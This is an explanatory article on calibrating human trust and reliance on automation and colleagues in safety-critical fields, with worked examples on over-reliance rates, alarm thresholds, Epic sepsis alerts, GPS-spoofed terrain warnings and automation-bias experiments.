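# Trust in safety-critical work: medicine, the military, policing, airline flying and nuclear power

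## What does it mean to trust a machine or a colleague the right amount?

In safety-critical work, a mistake can take away someone's life or liberty. Doctors, soldiers, police officers, airline crews and nuclear plant operators cannot check everything they depend on. A radiologist may read scans with software that marks suspicious areas. A pilot shares the cockpit with an autopilot and another pilot, and a reactor operator knows the state of the core only through instruments. People in these jobs decide many times in a shift whether to act on what a machine shows or a colleague tells them. Errors get through when they trust too readily, or when they trust too little to accept help that would have prevented the error.

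### Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust is a person's attitude that a machine or another person will help them achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. This definition follows Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by two University of Iowa engineers that supplied much of the field's vocabulary. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what a machine or colleague says or does. Reliability is how often a system or person performs correctly under stated conditions, regardless of how much anyone trusts it.

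People can use a tool more while trusting it less, as programmers do with AI. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), from the programming site Stack Overflow, reports a 2025 survey of more than 49,000 developers in which use of AI tools was rising while trust in them fell. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% of respondents used the tools or planned to, yet 46% distrusted their accuracy and only 33% trusted it. These positions are consistent, because a programmer can run a suggestion and throw it away if it fails, so there is little risk in using a distrusted tool. These figures don't measure how reliable the tools are. Respondents complained of code that looks plausible and compiles but still wastes their time, though their complaints don't show how often this happens.

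How much people trust someone's expertise can also differ from how often they ask that person for help. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) thought their human instructors had more expertise than AI systems, but they turned to the AI more often because asking a person had social drawbacks.

Lee and See explain why trust in a system doesn't always lead people to rely on it. Beliefs about the system shape trust, which is an attitude towards it. Trust shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or be confident enough in their own skill not to bother. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite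 low, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more.

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) changed an aid's reliability while people were using it. Their 80 participants, all online workers, judged whether an image held more blue or more orange squares (the split was 51 to 49), then saw the aid's answer and could change their own. Over 300 trials, the aid improved from 50% to 100% correct for half of them and worsened from 100% to 50% for the rest. Stated trust stayed flat in both groups, but when people disagreed with the aid, the share of times they switched to its answer drifted up in one group and down in the other. The drift was slight, and only the difference between the groups was statistically significant. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people's behaviour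 can change while their stated trust stays the same than that people track reliability well.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. All three apply to a hospital program that warns nurses of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Performance is what the program does, especially its record of true and false warnings. Process is how it works, including which measurements it uses and whether its method suits the patient. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the hospital is using it for that. A program built for adult wards may have a good record and a sensible method but still be the wrong one to trust on a children's ward.

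*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is the usual starting point for trust between people. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not the truster can monitor that party. This makes trust an intention, which comes one step after attitude in Lee and See's chain. The willingness depends on the truster's general inclination to trust and on how the truster sees the other person's ability (skill in the task at hand), integrity (adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable) and benevolence (wanting to do the truster good).

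Trust can fail if any one of these is missing. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee choosing a mentor. A mentor who means well but doesn't know the organisation could damage the employee's career, and one who is able and honest but has no particular attachment to the employee might use an admitted mistake to serve the company. Ability is also specific to a domain, so a colleague may deserve trust to do the analysis but not to deal with the client. Predictability isn't enough for trust either, because people won't risk bringing bad news to a superior who always punishes them for it.

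Lee and See match the grounds for trusting a person with those for trusting a machine, pairing ability with performance, integrity with process and benevolence with purpose. The last pair is the weakest match, because a machine has no good or ill will toward anyone, and Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties who appear to act of their own will. A colleague can have a motive to hide a mistake, while with a machine the similar worry is about the people who designed, sold or installed it.

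Lee and See report that trust tends to be stable when it has several grounds and can be volatile when it has only one. For example, someone who knows only that a device has always worked has little reason to keep trusting it the first time it fails.

Lee and See judge whether trust is the right amount in three ways. Calibration, in their narrow sense, is the match between how much a person trusts a system and what the system can do. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose one blood analyser is right 99% of the time and another 71%, and a nurse treats each as right about 85% of the time. The nurse's trust is right on average but has no resolution, because it is too low for the good machine and too high for the poor one. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function, such as one mode of an autopilot rather than the whole autopilot,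 and to a particular moment.

People find it hard to adjust their trust as a machine's reliability changes from moment to moment. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 drivers in a simulated self-driving car that at times swerved hard towards the next lane for about 20 seconds. The drivers' reported trust fell at once and took time to recover after the fault had passed, but they watched the road more only while the fault lasted. Fully calibrated trust rises and falls with actual reliability across systems and situations, so it needs resolution and specificity as well as the right average level.

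### Misuse, disuse and the errors that follow

Parasuraman and Riley gave the failures their usual names in 1997. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped, and false alarms commonly cause it. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the people who must work with the result. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's misplaced trust may stem from a designer's or manager's decision.

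Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

In a single decision, over-reliance means accepting advice or an automatic action that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring advice or an automatic action that is right. Two habits contribute to over-reliance. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself.

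Over-reliance on an automated aid leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. A commission error is following a wrong automated instruction despite available contrary evidence, as when a nurse gives the dose on the screen although the chart shows that it cannot be right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers often describe over-reliance in terms of commission. Omissions are easier to undercount because they leave no record of advice that someone followed, so an audit that looks only at alerts will miss them.

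### Counting misplaced reliance

Two rates describe how a person handles advice:

over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Suppose an aid gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 90. The user follows 88 of the 90 right recommendations and 7 of the 10 wrong ones.

| | Followed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
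| Advice right | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Advice wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The user and the aid agree in 95% of cases, but this high rate hides the user's over-reliance. The user rejects 2 of the aid's 90 correct answers, an under-reliance rate of about 2%, and accepts 7 of its 10 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 70%. The agreement rate hides this because the aid's right answers outnumber its wrong ones nine to one. The more accurate the aid, the harder over-reliance is to detect from agreement alone. If each case has only two possible answers, the user gets 91 right, one more than the aid would alone, because the user corrects three of the aid's errors but rejects two of its correct answers.

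Another user could also agree 95% of the time by following all 90 right recommendations and 5 of the 10 wrong ones, and would get 95 decisions right. A third could follow all 10 wrong recommendations and 85 of the 90 right ones, and would get 85 right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example with a wider range. If an aid is right 66.7% of the time and a user follows it 66.7% of the time, their joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

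The over-reliance rate is imprecise because it rests on only ten cases. Seven out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%.

Researchers also disagree about what to divide by. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases in which the user's own first answer differed from the advice, because nobody can switch to an answer they already hold. If the user had independently made the same mistake in 4 of the 10 wrong cases, 6 disagreements remain. The user gave way in 3 of them, so the over-reliance rate is 50%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives a formula that divides by all initial disagreements, including those in which the advice was right. If the advice was right in 18 further disagreements, the rate is 3 ÷ 24, or 12.5%. The same behaviour can therefore give a rate of 70%, 50% or 12.5%, so readers need to know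 the denominator before comparing percentages from different studies.

### Sound decisions with bad outcomes

All these rates use hindsight, since they sort advice by whether it proved right, which the person deciding did not know. If an aid is right nine times in ten, its user is right less often alone, and nothing about the present case suggests trouble, following the aid is the sound choice. It will still end badly one time in ten, but that does not show that the trust was misplaced. Similarly, a correct dose does not show that someone who accepted it without reading it used good judgement.

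*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares the user of a decision aid with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it. It defines over-reliance as following the aid more often than the ideal decision-maker would when the aid's recommendation differs from the user's own.

We can apply their method to the example, where user and aid disagree at first in 24 cases, with the aid right in 18 and the user in 6. If nothing in the case notes helps to tell which is right, the best policy is to follow the aid in all 24. This gets 90 of the 100 cases right, and anyone who does it has an over-reliance rate of 100% by the hindsight formula. If the notes instead contain enough for an ideal reader to sort the disagreements perfectly, that reader gets 96 right, missing only the 4 cases that user and aid both get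 wrong, compared with 91 for the actual user.

Guo and colleagues divide such a shortfall into losses from following the aid too often and losses from following it at the wrong times. This user followed the aid in 19 of the 24 disagreements. An ideal user who also followed it 19 times would accept all 18 right recommendations and one wrong one, and would get 95 cases right. So following too often accounts for one of the five lost cases, and following at the wrong times accounts for the other four. Telling this user to trust the aid less would address the smaller part of the problem.

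Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers distinguish calibrated trust from appropriate reliance in theory but measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users agree with an aid and follow it. The objection is fair and applies to much of this literature. Trust can stay the same while behaviour changes, as it did in Holland and colleagues' study, so neither a count of behaviour nor a trust questionnaire can substitute for the other. Both trust and reliance are also hard to measure at work.

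Benk and Sokol go on to argue that calibration makes sense only where a question has a settled right answer. They describe a hiker in fog whose AI tool correctly picks the shorter path, which turns out to have no shelter from the storm; the hiker slips and suffers a head injury. The tool was right about which path was shorter, but that doesn't establish that length was the right thing to ask about. They make the same criticism of Guo and colleagues, whose ideal decision-maker needs known goals and known possibilities. The objection applies more to some safety-critical decisions than to others. There is an answer to whether a shadow on a scan is cancer, even if it comes late, but a commander's choice to strike now or wait may depend on disputed aims, in which case the two rates are much less informative.

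### What the five domains share

Medicine, the military, policing, airline flying and nuclear power are very different fields, but they share conditions that make trust hard to calibrate. Any one person rarely experiences a serious failure. If an aid errs once in 1,000 uses and a worker uses it 200 times a year, the worker will meet an error about once in five years and has an 82% chance of an error-free year. If the aid errs ten times as often, that chance is still about 13%. Personal experience is the evidence people find most convincing, but it is a poor way to tell a good system from a dangerous one.

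When the stakes are high, a single failure can outweigh years of smooth service, so a good average is not enough. Time pressure keeps people from checking when checking matters most. Feedback is also poor. A doctor may never hear that a patient sent home fell ill elsewhere, and an officer may not learn until long afterwards, if at all, that the person arrested was innocent. People who don't hear about errors can't adjust how much they trust or rely on a machine or colleague in response.

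There is little research on these conditions. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of studies of AI advice in risky settings, found that few had directly measured what people do after an aid's performance worsens. It also found that when people reported less trust in an aid, their reliance on it did not consistently change to match. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 used novices, mostly online workers with no professional stake in the answer.

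## When should an operator act on a warning?

A warning is the simplest advice a machine can give, because it either sounds or doesn't. The nurse or pilot who hears it must decide what to do before anyone knows whether the danger is real. The right decision depends on how likely the danger is once the warning has sounded, and on how much worse it would be to ignore a real danger than to respond to a false alarm. People tend to consider only the likelihood, so they stop responding to warnings that are usually false but still worth obeying.

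### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each check by a warning device has four possible outcomes. The device can sound when there is danger (a hit) or when there is none (a false alarm), and it can stay silent when there is danger (a miss) or when there is none (a correct rejection).

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, explains why no alarm setting avoids both misses and false alarms. Serious bleeding lowers blood pressure, for example, but so does sleep, and a badly fitted cuff can give a low reading, so some safe patients have the same reading as some who are in danger. An alarm that sounds below 90 millimetres of mercury will miss fewer emergencies than one that sounds below 77, but it will also give more false alarms. Only better measurements, or better use of them, can reduce both errors at once. Designers in most safety-critical fields choose sensitive settings because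 they would rather have false alarms than misses.

### How likely the danger is after a warning

The hit rate is the share of real dangers that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of checks with no danger present that do. An operator who has just heard an alarm needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of warnings that are true. It depends on the hit rate, the false alarm rate and the base rate, which is how common the danger is before any warning.

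Suppose a danger is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and a device detects it 99% of the time but also sounds in 1% of safe checks. In 100,000 checks there will be 100 dangers and 99,900 safe cases. The device will sound for 99 of the dangers and 999 of the safe cases. That makes 1,098 warnings, of which about 9% are true. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does the same sum for any values:

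positive predictive value = (p × h) ÷ [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate. The numerator is the share of all checks that produce a true warning, and the denominator is the share that produce any warning, true or false.

Although this device is right in 99% of its checks, 91% of its warnings are false, because safe cases are so common that 1% of them far outnumber the dangers. With the same device, half the warnings would be true if the danger were ten times as common, and only about 1% if it were ten times as rare. Police get false matches for the same reason when they search for a face in a large database. The device's silence is much stronger evidence than its warnings, since only one of its 98,902 silent checks misses a danger.

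### The rule for acting

Let P be the probability of danger once the warning has sounded. Someone who ignores the warning risks an expected cost of P × C(miss), and someone who responds risks (1 − P) × C(false alarm). Responding is the better choice when the expected cost of ignoring the warning is larger, which rearranges to:

P > C(false alarm) ÷ [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

C(miss) is the extra harm from ignoring a real danger instead of responding to it, so it is small if a response would not have helped. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. The warning in the example is true only 9% of the time, but that is well above the threshold, so the operator should act on it. Responding to all 1,098 warnings leads to 999 needless responses, while ignoring them all lets 99 dangers through, which does as much harm as 9,900 needless responses.

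An operator can obey a warning without taking the full emergency action. A nurse can check the patient before giving antibiotics, which is better if the check takes little effort, shows whether the warning is right and causes no harmful delay. Airline crews do not have time to check when a collision-avoidance system gives a command, so their procedures require them to follow it at once.

The rule treats each warning separately, which is a weakness on a busy ward. The tenth false alarm in an hour may do more harm than the first because it takes the nurse away from another patient. As C(false alarm) rises, so does the probability of danger needed to justify a response.

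### Why people stop responding

After many false alarms, people answer more slowly or not at all, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured it in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* by giving 138 students a demanding hand-eye coordination task while alarms sounded. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' accuracy, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The remaining 10% or so answered either all of the alarms or none.

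Psychologists call the majority's habit probability matching. If people can't tell true alarms from false ones, answering a quarter of the alarms catches only a quarter of the dangers. In the worked example, someone who answered 9% of the warnings would respond to about 9 of the 99 dangers the device detected. The students had some reason to hold back, because answering took attention from their main task, but under the rule for acting they should have answered either every alarm of a given kind or none.

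People do the same when money is at stake and there is no pattern to exploit, according to *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*. When the experimenters described the strategy of always choosing the more likely outcome, many of those who had matched rated it as better. Those who matched also scored lower on a test of whether people stop to question an intuitive answer. Matching therefore looks like a habit that people can overrule if they think about it. An operator in the middle of another task is unlikely to stop and think, which is a good reason to settle the response beforehand in a written procedure.

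An alarm also affects what people do while it is silent. A nurse may leave a patient alone for longer, trusting the monitor to sound if something goes wrong. Researchers often call responding to an alarm "compliance" and relaxing during its silence "reliance", a narrower sense of the word than usual. False alarms mainly reduce compliance. After misses, people mainly rely on the alarm less, so they go back to watching the readings themselves and have less attention for other work. Many false alarms can also reduce reliance, because people may lose confidence in the device altogether. Silence can also be misleading, as on Air France 447, where the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled.

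In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled 22 studies and estimated that people do better without an aid once its reliability falls below about 70%. Some people still detect more with an aid below that level than with none, but they have to spend extra attention on it and their other tasks suffer.

The 70% is the share of all an aid's judgements that are correct, not the share of its warnings that are true. The device in the worked example is 99% reliable, but only 9% of its warnings are true. A device that never sounded would be right in 99.9% of the same checks and would be useless. Experimenters have to make dangers common enough for participants to meet several in a session, so their 70% is a poor guide to alarms for rare events.

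### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospital staff suffer from alarm fatigue when they hear so many alarms that they stop responding promptly. Sepsis alerts are a well-documented source of false alarms. In 2018 the medical-records company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a risk score, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, which means that a patient who would develop sepsis would get a higher score than one who would not 63% of the time, against 50% by chance. Patient Safety Solutions, which publishes advice for hospitals, reports that in this study, carried out at the University of Michigan, the model flagged 18% of all patients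 yet missed 67% of those with sepsis, and that 12% of its alerts were correct.

An alert thus raised a patient's chance of having sepsis only from 7% to 12%, and the absence of an alert lowered it only to about 5%. The false alarms alone did not make the model useless. Under the rule for acting, a quick look at a flagged patient was worthwhile if overlooking sepsis did more than about seven times as much harm as a needless look, which is easy to believe because sepsis can kill. The misses were a greater failing, because staff could not safely relax when there was no alert.

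Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the area under the curve in outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools in general did worse in outside tests than the company had reported.

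Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the original used a formula with fixed weights, while the new version learns from each hospital's patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, though more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

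*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The researchers also set each health system's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. At that threshold, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% of those flagged by the old one.

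| Health system | Visits with sepsis | False alarm rate | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 21 |

MetroHealth's false alarm rate was a third of Oregon's, yet a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The last column looks worse than the one before it because the model rescores patients every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts, and an alert counts as true only if sepsis begins within 12 hours.

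At Michigan, the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases, up from 33% for the old version in the 2021 study, with the same false alarm rate. But sepsis was less common among the patients in the later study, so the share of warnings that were true rose only from 12% to 13%, and a nurse there would find the alerts false about as often as before. About 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, too early for the model to give a dependable score.

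For the cases it caught, the new version typically warned clinicians 1.4 to 7.1 hours before they first ordered a relevant test or antibiotics, depending on the health system. That is enough time for an alert to be useful if someone acts on it. Wong and colleagues found that staff face many false alarms, but they did not measure how much fatigue these cause, how often staff ignored the alerts, or whether fewer patients died.

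### False terrain warnings in the cockpit

Airliners carry a system that compares the aircraft's position with a map of high ground and warns the crew to pull up if a collision looks likely. Pilots learn to obey it at once, which makes sense when a needless climb does little harm and ignoring a real warning could kill everyone on board. The position usually comes from satellite navigation such as GPS, and interference with those signals has made false warnings much more common. Jamming blocks the signal, while spoofing replaces it with a counterfeit, so the system may show an aircraft next to a mountain when it is actually in open sky.

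IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that reports of spoofing rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025 and reports of jamming by 67%. Reports can increase simply because crews know what to look for, so data from aircraft recorders are a useful check. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) used these data and found that losses of the GPS signal rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. By that measure, the problem doubled in four years but has recently levelled off. However, the recorder data cover lost signals, and IATA is still working on a way to count counterfeit ones.

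Neither series includes terrain warnings, but Treeriya's *Operational Challenges and Best Practices in Managing GNSS RFI* gives a tally for Thai Airways. In 2024 and 2025, the airline logged spoofing on 499 of 2,793 flights. It also logged 255 false or suspect "pull up" warnings, which made up 32% of the effects it recorded. About 82% of the interference events happened in cruise.

An airliner cruising at 11,000 metres is higher than any mountain, so the base rate of the danger is zero and a terrain warning is false no matter how bad a collision would be. Obeying it also carries a risk. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a July bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), reports that some false warnings had led to fast, uncoordinated climbs. The aircraft's systems also give a "pull up" warning priority over a traffic alert, so a crew climbing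 in response to a false warning may get less notice of another aircraft. A pilot who told The Guardian about a flight with spoofed navigation signals did nothing when warned, despite years of training to pull back on the controls. This was correct under the rule for acting, because the pilot had expected false warnings and knew that the aircraft was at a safe height.

Near the ground the same warning may be true. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes an executive at the avionics maker Honeywell, who cited EASA figures showing that a quarter of some 6,000 reported spoofing events occurred on approach. On 2 December 2025 a Dan Air Airbus A319 was descending towards Bacău in Romania when its GPS failed several times. According to preliminary data in *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, from the French accident investigation bureau BEA, the aircraft was about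 four nautical miles to the right of the approach path while its navigation system still showed high accuracy. A terrain warning sounded and the crew climbed. The regional newspaper Deșteptarea reported that the aircraft landed safely about 25 minutes later and that the airline blamed spoofing. The Romanian inquiry will have to establish how close the ground was, but a crew that far off course had good reason to obey the warning.

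A habit of ignoring the warning in cruise could therefore be fatal if pilots carried it into the approach. *Safety vs. Security* (2019) suggests that trust falls quickly. In its simulator experiment, pilots heard false terrain warnings as they came in to land. Two thirds broke off the first approach, and they generally called their response automatic. Twelve pilots switched the system off, 11 of them on a second approach, and none of the 12 would trust it later in the flight. Switching it off stopped the distraction but also removed the protection from real terrain. The pilots knew that no one could die in a simulator, so the experiment is better evidence of how soon pilots stop tolerating false warnings than of how many crews would switch the system off in the air.

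Interference can also suppress a warning that should sound. In The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025), a vice-president of the Dutch airline pilots' association said that missing warnings were as dangerous as false ones. Pilots can't easily tell when a warning might be suppressed, because no cockpit alert identifies spoofing, which is harder to notice than jamming. Spanish officials told a meeting attended by IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation, that even obvious jamming can set off false "pull up" warnings. EASA recommends that crews compare their position with ground-based radio beacons and prepare for interference before they reach an affected area. The agency has not classed the problem as an unsafe condition that would justify compulsory measures.

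### Changing the threshold or grading the alarm

Raising the threshold is an obvious way to reduce false alarms. The table applies this to the earlier example of 100 dangers in 100,000 checks, assuming that the measurements for safe and dangerous cases form two bell curves of equal width. A needless response counts as 1 unit of harm, and a missed danger counts as 100.

| Alarm setting | Dangers detected | False alarms | Warnings that are true | Cost if people answer every warning | Cost if people match |
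|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99 | 999 | 9% | 1,100 | 9,200 |
| Intermediate | 97 | 239 | 29% | 575 | 7,300 |
| Strict | 82 | 10 | 89% | 1,760 | 2,650 |

For people who answer every warning, the intermediate setting is the best possible, even though 71% of its warnings are false. A designer who insisted that most warnings be true would let too many dangers through. But if people answer warnings in proportion to their accuracy, as most of Bliss and colleagues' students did, the strict setting performs far better than the others, even though it misses 18 dangers. The best threshold therefore depends on how people respond to the alarm. A theoretical model of blood-pressure alarms gives a similar result. With the alarm set at 90 millimetres of mercury, clinicians who responded in proportion to its accuracy would answer only 8.6% of alarms, and the best threshold for them would be 77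 millimetres.

Experimental evidence on cockpit traffic alerts supports a more sensitive setting. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, alerts with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task, while alerts that tended to miss hurt performance. The difference may be that a pilot with a traffic display can look for the other aircraft, while a student who hears only a tone cannot check the alarm. In laboratory experiments, people ignore far fewer alarms when they can check whether an alarm is true, though this also depends on how busy they are.

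Another remedy is to grade the alarm, with an urgent signal for strong evidence and a mild one for weak evidence. Suppose the urgent signal uses the strict threshold in the table and the mild one covers everything between the strict and intermediate thresholds. About 89% of urgent signals and about 6% of mild ones would be true. People who responded to each signal as often as it was true would act on 74 of the 100 dangers, compared with 28 for a single alarm at the intermediate threshold. A strict alarm alone would give them nearly all of this gain. The mild signal is useful only if someone checks it, but its 6% chance of being true is still well above the 1% at which a response becomes worthwhile. Blood-pressure modelling also favours graded alarms when clinicians can answer only a limited number, but *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* left the benefits of grading for further research.

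When Wong and colleagues simulated silencing repeat sepsis alerts for eight hours, the number of alerts fell substantially, but a high share were still false. They suggest that nurses screen flagged patients at the bedside, so that staff take an alert as a reason for a quick check rather than an instruction to treat.

Terrain warnings can't be true at cruising altitude, so crews can turn them off there without losing real ones, which a single threshold can't ensure. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), which studied false GPS positions for airline crews, advises pilots to switch off the terrain system's look-ahead function at that altitude if their airline has approved the procedure. Disconnecting GPS from the flight computer is not enough, because the terrain system can still receive the false position. Crews have to restore the look-ahead function before they descend, and the position it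 uses may still be wrong. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

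## Why do people stop checking a system that usually works?

When an alarm sounds, the operator knows there is something to decide, but much automation gives no such prompt. An autopilot holds its course for hours, and the pilot's job is to notice if it stops doing so. People often do this job badly when the automation works steadily. Checking less is partly sensible, because a system that rarely fails needs less checking, but it is hard to tell how much less is justified.

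### Monitoring a steady system

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

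After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Participants caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not reliability varied, but missed them when other work competed for their attention. A good record can't fully explain the missed failures, because the constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor.

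### Following a false instruction

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested professional pilots of highly automated aircraft in a simulator. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the experimenters reminded them of five signs of an engine fire besides the automated alert. The alerting system then reported a fire that did not exist, and nearly all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

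These pilots went against their own judgement of the risks, although shutting down an engine on weak evidence can be right if a fire would be bad enough. The experiment can't show how many would have made the same mistake without the alerting system. Aviation Today also describes a separate study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

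In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared students who worked with and without an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid was correct 88 times, failed to announce 6 events and gave 6 false instructions.

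| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| 6 false instructions | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. They also followed 65% of its false instructions. Only one student followed none of the six, and 23% followed them all. (Students without the aid had no false instructions to follow, so their score in that row comes from subtracting the other rows from the total.)

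The aid still improved the students' overall score, because it was right so often. They gained about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and lost about 6 on the 12 bad events, so the aid would have done net harm if a mistake on a bad event mattered more than 1.8 times as much as one on an ordinary event.

These students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82% when it was really 94%, so they underrated the aid and over-relied on it at the same time.

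### What wears checking down

Divided attention explains much, but not all, of what Parasuraman and colleagues found. Skitka's students steered no more accurately with the aid than without it and reported just as much effort, so any attention they withdrew from the gauges did not visibly improve anything else. An earlier review that Romeo and Conti (2025) discuss in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* found automation bias even in people with a single task. Mental load mattered more than the number of tasks, especially how hard it was to verify that the automation was working.

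A run of successes also changes what people expect to find. A nurse who has compared a pump's display with the prescription 500 times, and found a match every time, expects the next comparison to be wasted. In Skitka's experiment, students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often followed fewer of them, a correlation of −0.44. (Skitka's text describes the relation the other way round, but the measure was the estimated percentage of failures.)

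Every check takes effort, and few find a problem. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts and tend to go with first impressions. But saving effort isn't the only reason people make commission errors, in which they follow a computer's wrong advice despite contrary evidence. Some never look at that evidence, while others look but discount it or don't take it in. A clearer display might help people who don't look, but it would do little for someone who has seen the right reading and decided to believe the computer.

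People also tend to work less hard when they share a job, and this can happen when they share it with a machine. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. They answered the questionnaire at the end, so they may have been describing what they had done rather than why they did it.

In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and the pairs did not do significantly better than the individuals. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six false instructions. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same one only about 10% of the time. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so no pair had two full-time monitors.

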